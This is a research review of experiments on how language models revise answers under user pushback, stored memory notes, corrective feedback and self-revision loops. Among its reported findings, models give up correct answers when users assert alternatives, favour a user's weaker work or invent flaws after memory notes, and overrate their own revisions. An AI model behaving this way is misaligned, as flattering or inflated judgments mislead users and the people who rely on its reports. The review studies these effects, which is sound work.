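Models are seldom told how accurate a user is, so they have to guess how much the user knows. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked whether an argument persuades a model more when a user gives it as a reply than when the model judges it as one of two options.

Kim and Khashabi had eight models reason through multiple-choice questions from five datasets, on subjects from everyday common sense to medicine. They kept questions on which another model, the challenger, had given a different answer, and chose them so that the first model was right about half the time and the challenger was right whenever the first model was wrong. In one format, the user replied to the model's answer with the challenger's full reasoning. In the other, the model received the question and both answers in a single message and had to choose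 the more accurate answer.

Seven of the eight models adopted the challenger's answer more often when it came in a user's reply than when the two answers were shown side by side. Llama 3.3 70B adopted it 86.0% of the time after a user's reply and 56.5% of the time side by side. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 36.2% and 26.5%, and for DeepSeek V3 the difference was small. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often after a user's reply (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%).

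Much shorter messages from the user also changed answers. "The answer should be C" changed 84.5% of answers on average, far more than a full argument did, even though it gave no reasons. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" changed 53.8%, and a message containing only the letter C changed 24.1%.

These totals mix good changes with bad ones. If H is the share of its wrong answers that a model gives up and F the share of its right ones, d' measures how well it tells when to switch, and a negative c means that it leans towards switching. The values below use the average rates of the eight models:

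| How the challenge arrived | Wrong answers given up | Right answers given up | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| User's reply, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| User's reply, letter only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 64.5% | 42.5% | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| "The answer should be C" | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.77 | −1.08 |

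The format changed c much more than d'. Each model's d' differed by less than 0.2 between the user's full argument and the side-by-side format, and was higher side by side for five models and lower for three. A user's reply therefore made most of these models more likely to switch, but hardly affected how well they could tell when they should switch.

This also qualifies Kim and Khashabi's claim that blunt assertions make models give way indiscriminately. After "The answer should be C", the models gave up three-quarters of their right answers but nearly all of their wrong ones, and d' was 0.77, no lower than for the other messages. When models give way this often, d' depends heavily on the assumption of bell curves, so this value is weak evidence that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

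Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a disputed answer to a model as a comparison in a new conversation. They report a net accuracy gain of 24.6% from this format, but that figure is the rate at which the model gave up wrong answers minus the rate at which it gave up right ones. The model was initially right on half the questions, so its accuracy rose by about 12 points, compared with about 11 after a user's full argument.

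The better reason for the recommendation is that models outside this experiment are usually right more than half the time. Suppose a model is right in a share p of disputes, and it gives up right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Switching costs it accuracy if

p × 0.452 > (1 − p) × 0.664,

which is true when p is above about 60%. In the side-by-side format the limit is about 64%. A model that is right in 80% of disputes would lose accuracy in both formats, but about 9 points less side by side.

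In the comparison between formats, the challenger's argument no longer comes from a user, and the model's own answer no longer appears in the assistant's turn. If seeing its own answer makes a model less likely to switch, as it did for Gemma 3, then moving that answer should have made models switch more. They switched less, so the effect of the argument coming from a user may be stronger than the difference between formats suggests. The short messages also differ in more than tone, because the drier one included an instruction to take the model's "prior analysis" into account and "The answer should be C" did not.

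Argument quality still had some effect. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. On average, the user's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the challenged model's when that model switched sides, and 2.6 points lower when it held firm.

Being able to distinguish its own words from supplied ones evidently does not help a model keep its answers. Llama 3.3 70B was by far the best at making this distinction in the word-pair experiment, but here it gave up 97.5% of its right answers after being told "The answer should be C".

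### Estimating one's own accuracy from feedback

Over a long conversation, a model could learn from approval and criticism which subjects it is good at. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could do this when the feedback was incomplete and sometimes wrong.

Each model answered questions from 20 MMLU subjects in 50 sessions of 50 turns. Another language model played the user and commented on every answer. Each simulated user was an expert in three subjects, where it was told to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In other subjects, it accepted right answers, but it also accepted some wrong ones or only expressed doubt. After each session, the model estimated how accurate it had been in each subject. The score was 1 minus the average error, so a model whose estimates were off by 20 percentage points on average would score 0.8.

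Yin and colleagues compared five levels of information. The table averages the individual scores of the 18 models. It has two rows for the feedback level because either the model or a simple calculation can use the feedback.

| Basis of the estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| A fixed 50% for every subject | 0.62 |
| The model's own estimate, without any history | 0.75 |
| The model's own estimate, after reading the feedback | 0.67 |
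| One overall average of the feedback, used for every subject | 0.74 |
| An exact count of right answers | 1.00 |
| The model's report of figures that it was handed | 1.00 |

Reading the feedback made the estimate worse in 15 of the 18 models. The most extreme case was GLM-5, which was right 95.8% of the time and whose score dropped from 0.90 to 0.57. Eleven models beat the overall average with no history, but only six did after reading the feedback. Yin and colleagues report that the overall average came first for 14 models, but they compared it with statistical methods that estimate each subject separately, not with the models' own estimates.

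Beating the overall average is harder than it sounds. With 50 questions spread over 20 subjects, most subjects have only two or three questions. Say a model knows that it is right 80% of the time in a subject, and the session contains two questions on it. Its observed accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the expected error of its perfectly sensible estimate is

0.64 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

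which gives a score of 0.74. Several models without a history scored about as well as this calculation allows. The feedback contains evidence about what happened in that particular session, so a model that reads it could in principle do better. That makes the decline more striking.

The strongest models counted verdicts accurately but seem to have made no allowance for wrong ones. When three models received complete and correct verdicts on 398 answers, GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.995. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored only 0.84, though it could repeat finished statistics without error. With 30% of the verdicts flipped, GPT-5.5 dropped to 0.72 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.76. Plain counting would do about as badly, because if a model is right 93% of the time, flipping 30% of the verdicts makes it look right only 67% of the time, an error of 26 points.

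Missing feedback lowered scores more than incorrect feedback did. Yin and colleagues counted approvals and criticisms across all of a model's sessions, which gave an average score of 0.85. Correcting the false verdicts raised it to 0.89, and it reached 1.00 only when the missing verdicts were supplied. A model that treats silence or a vague reply as a bad sign would underestimate itself. This could explain some of the low scores, but the experiment does not test it.

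Even without feedback, some models estimated their own accuracy very badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro underestimated its accuracy by 68 points on average, and the three Claude models underestimated theirs by 15 to 23 points. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are smaller and much less accurate, overestimated theirs by 20 points or more.

A good description of past performance may not predict future performance either. In a smaller test with six set-ups, Yin and colleagues used results on four questions per subject to predict results on the next four. Subject-by-subject figures predicted better than the overall average in only two of the six set-ups.

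### Notes from an earlier conversation

A user's feedback can outlast a conversation because many assistants now write notes about the user and load them at the start of later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) examines how such notes affect a model's grading of the user's work.

In the first session, a user wrote one of two kinds of message. In one, the user described a painful event such as losing a pet or a job, asked for kindness, and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurts. In the other, the user had failed an exam or suffered another setback because earlier feedback hadn't pointed out errors, and resented having been reassured. A neutral reminder prompted the model to write a note. In a new session, the model received that note and some work the user claimed to have written.

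Notes about kindness made models more lenient. Liang and colleagues showed five Claude models pairs of poems and attributed the weaker poem in each pair to the user. With a note about kindness, every model preferred the user's poem more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, preferred it 52.5% of the time without the note and 84.0% with it. The effect was smaller on problems with a clear answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to object to 22.0% of wrong mathematical solutions without the note and 29.3% with it.

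Notes about rigor had a much larger effect on arguments. Without a note, the models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of the 40 sound arguments the experimenters wrote. With the note, this rose to 64.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 60.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The same kind of note lowered Claude Opus 4.7's preference for the user's poem from 55% to 24%, even though the user's poem was the stronger one in this test. All five models also gave lower grades to good olympiad proofs, but by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3.

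The content of the notes may explain why rigor had the larger effect. About 92% of the notes on rigor contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with about 48% of the notes on kindness. A user who complains about undeserved praise is asking for tougher feedback, so some change is reasonable. But the model should not invent flaws in sound arguments or prefer a worse poem because its author once lost a pet.

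OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also became more partial to the user's weaker poem, going from 65% to 93%. But notes on rigor changed its judgments only slightly, so the large effects of those notes may be specific to Claude models.

Liang and colleagues report how kindness notes affected judgments of flawed arguments and proofs, and how rigor notes affected judgments of sound ones. They don't report results for both flawed and sound work under the same note, so readers can't calculate d' to find out whether the note only changed how strictly the model judged. The study compared each kind of note with no note rather than with an unrelated note, but the two kinds pushed judgments in opposite directions, so the mere presence of a note can't explain the results. Each model wrote only ten notes of each kind, and the reported margins of error don't include the variation between notes.

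### When models hold on and when they give way

In most of these experiments models yielded too easily, but Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found the opposite in *DERELAB*. They gave models rules about invented things, such as that members of some class normally have a certain property, and asked whether a conclusion followed. They then added facts one at a time, some supporting the conclusion and others giving exceptions that defeated it, and repeated the question after each.

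Models usually kept accepting conclusions they had already accepted. On one set of rules, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time after a supporting fact and 3.5% of the time after a defeating one. Llama 3.1 70B recognized 85.1% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but withdrew the conclusion only 14.9% of the time.

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their measure can't distinguish giving too much weight to supporting facts from repeating the last answer. A model that always answers "yes" is right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. Repetition fits better with the latitude experiment, in which models gave agreement close to its proper weight but gave far too much to a visible answer. The size of the effect also depends on question order. One Gemma 4 model showed no bias until the experimenters asked about the new fact's effect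 first, and then the gap was 26 points.

These designs all compare a model's judgments before and after new information, or with and without it. They differ in what the model has to do to revise its answer. In the advice and rebuttal experiments, the message contradicts the model's answer and usually contains a replacement, so the model can switch by repeating a letter. An exception to a rule doesn't directly contradict the model's answer, so the model has to infer that the answer no longer holds.

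One of the messages that Kim and Khashabi tested supports this explanation. It informally pointed to the step where the model's reasoning went wrong but did not name the other answer. It changed 48.6% of answers, compared with 84.5% for "The answer should be C". For GPT-4.1 nano, the figures were 18.6% and 93.9%. Both messages were informal, so tone alone can't explain the difference, although the one naming C was also more assertive.

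Models are most likely to keep their own answer when it is visible and nothing directly contradicts it, and most likely to change it when someone asserts a specific alternative. A visible answer makes some models, such as Gemma 3 and o1-preview, less likely to change it, but has little effect on GPT-4o. In the latitude experiment, Gemma 3 12B almost always switched answers when its confidence was below a certain threshold and seldom when it was above, and a more accurate adviser raised that threshold. Stored notes also incline a model towards approval or criticism before it has read the work.

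Reasoning before answering helps in some of these situations. Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and defeating facts was 67 points on the rules that were hard for GPT-5.1, but only 1 point with its reasoning mode switched on. GPT-5 mini also reasons before answering, yet its gap on the same rules was 67 points.

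## What causes the reversals: evidence from token probabilities and internal states

No study has yet traced Gemma 3 12B's inversion inside the model. Ranjan and colleagues analysed only what the models wrote and leave the cause to future work on the network's internal activity. The evidence for each proposed cause comes from experiments with other tasks, usually on other models, and from how well its predictions fit the word-pair results.

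A good explanation has to predict three results from Gemma 3 12B's tests with feedback on 10-pair lists. It got about seven of ten source judgments wrong, this score varied little between runs, and the model's running accuracy fell early in the test and then partly recovered.

### Copying the failed action

Language models tend to repeat text that is already in the conversation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this tendency outweighs the effect of an error message. In the study, a small model acts as an agent. It writes commands for tools such as a calendar or an address book, and a program runs each command and returns the result. If a command fails, the transcript usually keeps it word for word, followed by the error message, to encourage the model to try something else.

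Gumaan took correct commands and spoiled them in fixed ways, for example by dropping a required argument or making the tool's name plural. The measurement compares how probable a model finds the spoiled command before it appears in the transcript and after it has appeared there and failed. The *corrective gain* is the drop in its log-probability:

G = log p(command | transcript before the attempt) − log p(command | transcript with the command and its error message)

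G is positive when the record of the failure made the command less likely, as intended, and negative when it made the command more likely. G is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

The record of a failure puts the command's wording into the transcript and also marks it as wrong. To separate these effects, Gumaan measured the command's probability in a third transcript, where the program's reply was neutral ("Call recorded."):

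copying term = log p(command | command and neutral reply) − log p(command | before)

meaning term = log p(command | command and error message) − log p(command | command and neutral reply)

The two terms add up to −G. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the copying term was 9.91 and the meaning term was 4.00, so G was −13.91. A rise of 13.91 nats makes the exact command about a million times more probable. Even after that rise, the model would have written the command out in full only 3% of the time, because it had been so improbable before.

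Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The fourth column shows the probability of the failed command when the choice is limited to that command, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often a model that always picks the most probable token would have repeated the failed command exactly.

| Model | Copying term | Meaning term | Failed command among four candidates, before and after | Exact repeats after failure |
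|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14, 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12, 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01, 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05, 0.48 | 27% |

G averaged −17.4 nats, or −1.03 nats per token of the command, which is a factor of 2.8 in each token's probability. (Gumaan calls it a factor in the odds, but a difference between log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities.) The failed command's average probability among the four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The command's wording accounted for 83% of the effect.

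If a model took the error message as a reason to avoid the command, the meaning term would be negative, but it was positive for all six models. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message has to mention the tool and the argument again, which repeats part of the command. Gumaan also compared the error message with a made-up report that the same command had succeeded. On average across the six models, the command was 0.8 nats more probable after the failure than after the success, so these models barely used the verdict.

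They did a little better on program repair, where three of them received real Python error messages. These messages made the faulty program slightly less likely than a neutral reply did, but the copying term was far larger. G per token was about the same as for the tool commands.

### How specific is the copying effect?

Copying could raise the probability of everything that resembles the transcript, including the correct command, which usually differs from the failed one in a single name or value. It raised the correct command's log-probability by 4.3 nats on average, but it raised the failed command's by 17.4, an increase 13.1 nats larger.

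Gumaan then varied the record of the failure for two of the models, SmolLM2 135M and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Shortening the error message, adding a hint about the right argument, or adding an instruction not to repeat failed commands made no reliable difference. When the transcript showed a different failed command instead, the log probability of the original command was 13.7 nats lower than after its own failure. About 5 nats of the two models' average 19-nat increase remained, probably because the two failed commands were variants of the same correct one and shared most of their tokens.

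A second copy of the command inside the error message raised its probability by a further 0.7 nats on average. Gumaan presents this as the sharpest contrast between wording and meaning, but the rise was 1.3 nats for SmolLM2 and only 0.1 for Qwen2.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the same command had failed twice, its probability rose by another 3.3 nats, and this rise appeared in both models.

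The most useful test removed the command from the transcript and left a short description of the problem, such as a badly formatted argument. This reduced the effect by 76% across all six models. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well for the two models Gumaan tried it on, so the benefit came from removing the command, not from the quality of the description. About 4 nats of the effect remained, so the failed command was still more likely than before the attempt.

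These results are strong evidence that small models copy failed commands, but weaker evidence about self-evaluation. Gumaan wrote the failed commands, which were only labeled as the models' own. Before the failure, none of the six models would have written the exact command. The results therefore show how a model behaves after its own turn includes a mistake it was unlikely to make. The same copying might occur if the command appeared in a user's message.

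Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 12B is seven times that size. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect shrinks as the models get larger because the copying term falls, but SmolLM2 is the only family in the test with more than one size. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, and leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan reports the estimate mainly to argue against relying on it. That seems right, and the estimate also seems too uncertain to explain why Gemma 3 12B differs from Llama 3.3 70B, which feedback helped.

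### Can copying invert a source judgment?

In the word-pair test, a model chooses between "internal" and "external". Both words are already in the transcript, and copying could favour whichever has appeared more often. A right answer adds the same word twice, once in the model's reply and once in the feedback, while a wrong answer adds each word once because the feedback names the other source.

A model that counted all these copies would never change its answer. If it started with "external", each correct answer would put "external" further ahead, and each wrong answer would leave the lead the same. It would therefore answer "external" throughout, get half the questions right and have a d' of zero. This resembles the models that favoured one answer, but not Gemma 3 12B.

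Copying leads to inversion only if the feedback influences the model more than its own replies do. The model would then behave like the judge, described earlier, that follows the running tally of correct sources and gets about 35% right. That is close to Gemma 3 12B's score, but the judge's running accuracy would keep falling, whereas Gemma 3 12B's partly recovered. The judge is certain to get the last question wrong because, by then, one source has been correct five times and the other four, so the remaining item must come from the less frequent source.

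Feedback also made the models miscopy more of the supplied words, so it did not simply make them copy more.

### Feedback attached to the wrong item

In the feedback version, the message gives the correct source of the previous word shortly before the new test word. The software labels the two parts "Feedback on previous response" and "current_trial", but a model could still mistake the previous word's source for the new word's. If the previous word was its own, the model would then answer "internal" for the new word, regardless of where the new word came from.

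The effect on accuracy follows from the make-up of the list. Suppose that 5 own and 5 supplied items come in random order. Whatever the source of the last item, 4 of the other 9 items share it and 5 do not. Each of the 9 is equally likely to be next, so the misplaced label is right with probability

4/9 ≈ 44%.

The first question has no earlier test answer to report on. If the model guesses there, its expected accuracy over the whole list is

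(0.5 + 9 × 4/9) / 10 = 45%,

and its average d' is about −0.2.

This calculation, which does not come from Ranjan and colleagues, shows that misplaced labels can push a model below chance even if it has no information about where any word came from. But the calculation gives 45% correct, far above Gemma 3 12B's 30%, so misplaced labels cannot be the whole cause when the items are in random order. They would also make results vary more between runs than they did, because the number of neighbouring items with the same source changes from one random order to the next. The standard deviation of d' would be about 0.7, compared with about 0.3 in the experiment.

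The calculation gives a different result if all runs used the order in PsychScanner's tutorial. In that order, a model that repeats the last named source gets only two or three of the ten questions right. If it answers the first question correctly, its running accuracy falls to 25% after four questions, rises to 43% after seven and ends at 30%. This looks a lot like the early fall and partial recovery in Gemma 3 12B's results. However, Ranjan and colleagues report a random order, and the resemblance could be a coincidence.

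The same mistake could happen during the study phase, where the feedback on one pair, which apparently names that pair's type, also comes just before the next pair. If the model later looks up "bread", it finds the right message, but the nearest description of a source belongs to the previous pair. In a random study order, using that description again gives the right answer 4 times in 9.

Anyone can check both versions against the transcripts Ranjan and colleagues released. If the model misplaces labels during the test, its answers should match the source named in the same message. If it goes back to the wrong label in the study phase, its answers should match the source of the pair before the tested pair in the study list. The two predictions are the same only when the test follows the study order. This check needs only a count of the answers, so it would make sense to run it before looking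 for a cause inside the network.

### Switching after "incorrect"

Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the inversion is an extreme case of the over-reaction to contradiction that Kumaran and colleagues found when they asked the same model about latitudes. The model also responds strongly to outside text in other settings. In Chen and colleagues' planted-error experiment, it flagged 30% of wrong claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning and 97% when a user's message repeated them.

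The latitude experiment is only loosely comparable, because there the adviser contradicted the answer that the model was about to confirm or change, while in the word-pair test "incorrect" refers to a word that the model will not judge again. An over-reaction can affect the next word only if it becomes a habit, such as switching answers after "incorrect" and keeping the same answer after "correct".

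With two options, a model with this habit always names the source that was correct for the previous item. After answering "external", it repeats that answer if it was right and switches to "internal" if it was wrong. Its answers are therefore identical to those of a model that misplaces the label or one that copies the last source named in the feedback, so no analysis of the existing answers can tell these causes apart. All three kinds of model are right 4 times in 9 when the order is random.

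Changing the feedback could show whether a model copies or misplaces labels or switches its answer after criticism. If the feedback said only "incorrect", a model that copies or misplaces labels would have no label to use, but one that switches after criticism would still switch. If the feedback named the correct source of the last word without saying whether the model got it right, the first model should still be affected and the second should not. A neutral reply such as "response recorded" would provide the baseline, as it did for Gumaan. Experimenters could also record the probabilities of "internal" and "external", which would show small shifts towards one answer even when the model's choice stays the same.

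### Learning that the labels mean the opposite

Feedback may instead teach the model to swap the two answers. The model could then still tell its own words from supplied ones, but it would call its own words "external". Of the causes considered here, this one best fits the term "response inversion".

Researchers have studied this kind of relearning with *flipped labels*. They show a model a few examples in the prompt with the labels swapped, such as positive film reviews marked negative, and see whether it applies the swap to new reviews. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that models of about GPT-3's size could eventually do this and smaller ones could not.

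Krishna Kumar repeated the test with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, which is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both because the two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that had learned the swap perfectly.

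The accuracy figures are more informative. Here they are for Llama 3.1 8B on the five tasks with two labels:

| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Same meaning? (MRPC) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Same question? (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

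With two labels, every wrong answer matches the flipped label. The model therefore followed the flipped labels on about half of the film reviews after eight flipped examples, up from less than a tenth. This is far from both learning the swap and ignoring it. One flipped example lowered accuracy on these reviews by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40, so further examples might have made the model follow the flipped labels on most reviews. However, flipped examples made the model much more accurate on the task in the last row, so the results do not support a simple reading.

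Even smaller models can learn swapped labels on some tasks. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, improved at using flipped labels as they received more examples, when the task depended on understanding the text in the prompt. Improvement is easy to achieve, since a model that starts with the normal meanings gets nearly everything wrong when scored against the flipped labels. Still, the result is evidence against a fixed size below which no model can learn a swap.

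Gemma 3 12B could therefore plausibly learn reversed labels from about ten examples. But it is unclear why it would, since the feedback in the word-pair experiment always named the correct source. The confusing wording might explain this, if the model took the source named after "INCORRECT" to be the wrong answer.

But a model that misread every correction in this way would take all its answers to be confirmed. Suppose it wrongly calls one of its own words "external". It would read the correction as rejecting "internal", so "external" would seem right. When its answer is right, the message names that answer and calls it correct. The feedback would therefore teach the model to keep answering as before, and would not push it from guessing towards inversion.

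Model size does not support this explanation either. If larger models adopt swapped labels more readily, Llama 3.3 should have been more likely to do so than Gemma 3 12B, but feedback made it more accurate. Llama may have been better at interpreting the feedback. If Gemma had learned a swap, its accuracy should have stayed low or fallen further as feedback accumulated, but it partly recovered.

### Does a model keep a trace of what it wrote?

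Of the possible causes, only learning reversed labels requires the model to have information about the source. Examining the network's internal states could settle whether the model has this information, because it might be present and usable even when the written answer is wrong.

Some earlier evidence suggests that models represent authorship internally. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found a direction in the model's activations, meaning a pattern across many of the numbers the network computes, that was related to recognizing its own text. Adding this pattern to the activations made the model more likely to claim it had written a text, and subtracting it made the model more likely to deny it. The chat model could tell its own writing from people's, but the base model could not, which suggests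 that the chat model relied on familiarity with the style it had acquired in later training.

Style is little help with a single word. "Nurse" after "doctor" looks the same whoever supplied it.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to memory of an act by putting an unrelated word in the assistant's turn and asking Claude models whether they had meant to write it. The models often said it was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the internal pattern for that word into the models' activity before the word appeared, they were more likely to say they had meant it. Their answers therefore seem to have depended partly on whether the word fitted their earlier internal state.

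This kind of check would work badly on the word pairs. It distinguishes words a model intended from words supplied by others, but the models wrote every word in the pairs themselves, copied or not, and each word was already a highly probable reply when they wrote it.

For Gemma 3 12B, the most direct experiment would be to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to identify whether each tested word was the model's own or supplied. If the probe succeeded while the model's answers were inverted, the activations would contain the source information, and the error would arise in how the model turned it into an answer. If the probe failed, the inversion would more likely come from a response pattern driven by the feedback. A success would need careful interpretation, because the blank is still in the transcript and the probe might detect it even if the model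 does not use it.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Llama 3.3's reversal needs a separate explanation, because feedback improved its source judgments while its confidence became misleading. One reason could be that a stated confidence rating measures something other than the chance of being right.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, with no indication that a second stage would follow. Kumaran then showed them their answer again and had them choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". For each model and question set, Kumaran calculated how well the first rating separated right answers from wrong ones (the Type 2 AUC) and how well it separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld.

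The models' stated confidence predicted their later decisions better than it predicted whether their answers were correct. In four models without reasoning, each tested on two sets of questions, the AUC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the later decision than for correctness when the models chose from labelled confidence levels. The probability that the models assigned to their chosen answer letter usually predicted the decision and correctness about equally well. It also identified right answers better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

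A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model roughly estimates its chance of being right, reports that estimate as its confidence, and later withholds every answer with a low estimate. That confidence will perfectly predict which answers the model withholds, but it will predict correctness imperfectly because the estimate is rough.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the letter probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUC 0.64), but it did not predict whether the answer was correct (median AUC 0.49). If the ratings had contained extra information about correctness, the second figure should have been above 0.5. The letter probabilities are an imperfect measure of the information a model has, but the result suggests that stated confidence has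 a component related to commitment and not to correctness.

The gap also appeared in models that reason before they answer, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. For these models, the letter probabilities are a poorer standard of comparison, because the written reasoning may already have settled much of the model's uncertainty.

Kumaran trained linear probes on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity right after it answered, before the model was told that it could withhold the answer. At the best layer, a probe for the later decision to give or withhold the answer reached an AUC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Some difference is expected, since the decision comes from the same network while correctness depends on facts that the network may not contain. But the decision probe also outperformed all the model's confidence measures combined, by about 0.12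 in AUC. Changing the activity along a direction related to stated confidence then shifted how often the model withheld answers, which is evidence of a causal link.

Gemma 3 27B, also one of the six models in the word-pair experiment, showed the same difference between the probes. But Kumaran did not give the models feedback or ask them about sources, so applying the result to the reversal in Llama 3.3 is an inference.

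It is a plausible one, because readiness to commit can differ between kinds of answer. Across the six models, feedback lowered confidence more for own items than for supplied ones. Ranjan and colleagues attribute Llama 3.3's low Type 2 AUC to a difference in confidence between the two sources, and a small example shows how that works. Say a model gets all five own items right with a rating of 4, and rates all five supplied items 5 but gets one of them wrong. The wrong answer has a higher rating than five of the right answers and ties with the other four, so

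Type 2 AUC = (5 × 0 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 ≈ 0.22.

The model is less confident about anything it calls its own, and its only error is on an item it does not call its own. It is no more confident in that wrong answer than in its right answers about supplied items. A reversal of this kind can occur without any signal that marks errors as successes. The example is simpler than the real results, in which Llama 3.3's ratings for supplied items became more informative with feedback.

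The work of Kumaran and colleagues on contradiction also applies less directly to confidence than to the answers, because they measured confidence from token probabilities and the word-pair experiment used stated ratings. Recording both measures in the same test would show whether they agree. If Llama 3.3's probabilities for "internal" and "external" still separated its right judgments from its wrong ones while its ratings did not, the problem would be in the ratings, not in the evidence behind the judgments.

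## Self-judgment in revision and agent loops

Most of the experiments described so far end after one or two judgments, but developers often run models in a loop. The model produces work, judges it or receives a verdict from outside, revises it, and starts the next round with a record of the earlier ones. In an *agent loop*, the work consists of actions, such as editing files or filling in web forms.

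A small bias matters more in a loop than in a single judgment, for two reasons. First, each round starts from whatever the last one kept, so a harmful change that the judge wrongly accepts stays in the work until a later round undoes it. Second, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version tends to keep versions whose scores are too high. Suppose a model writes a text and revises it ten times, all eleven versions are equally good, and each score equals the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.6 points too high on average, even though the individual scores are unbiased. If the model also favors its own work, the scores are too high from the start.

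### Revising without outside evidence

Two early studies cast doubt on self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran ten rounds in which a model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher. On Yoruba-to-English translations, scored from −25 to 0, GPT-4's scores were 8.06 points above a human rater's before any revision and 14.6 points above after ten rounds. The human scores did not measurably improve. When a program with access to a reference translation marked the errors instead, the score inflation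 shrank and the translations improved.

In one example, the speaker has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but kept the mistake. The score GPT-4 gave its own text rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

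Selection probably explains part of this growing gap. Xu and colleagues also had models choose the best of several of their own translations, without revising any. For Llama 2 7B, the inflation rose from 8.75 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. But the scores were already too high with only one translation, so selection cannot explain all of it.

Choosing among its own answers helps a model only if it is better at choosing answers than at writing them. In 54 of 56 experiments, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found no reliable evidence that models were. But the strongest models they tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, were slightly better at choosing on nearly all tasks.

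Newer results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. A second attempt lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. As with users' rebuttals, the effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those repaired) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

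Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics: 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191 ≈ +0.26

Llama 3.1 70B, reading: 0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 ≈ −0.01

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones but still lost accuracy, because it had so few wrong answers to correct. Zhang cites work that uses reinforcement learning to train models to check and correct themselves. Such training could change both rates.

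The smaller model's gain may be partly an artifact of the evaluation. Its initial accuracy of 17.4% is very low for problems on which GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in 2023. Zhang found that length limits and the rules for extracting answers can change the results, so some "repairs" may be answers that the scoring program could read only on the second attempt.

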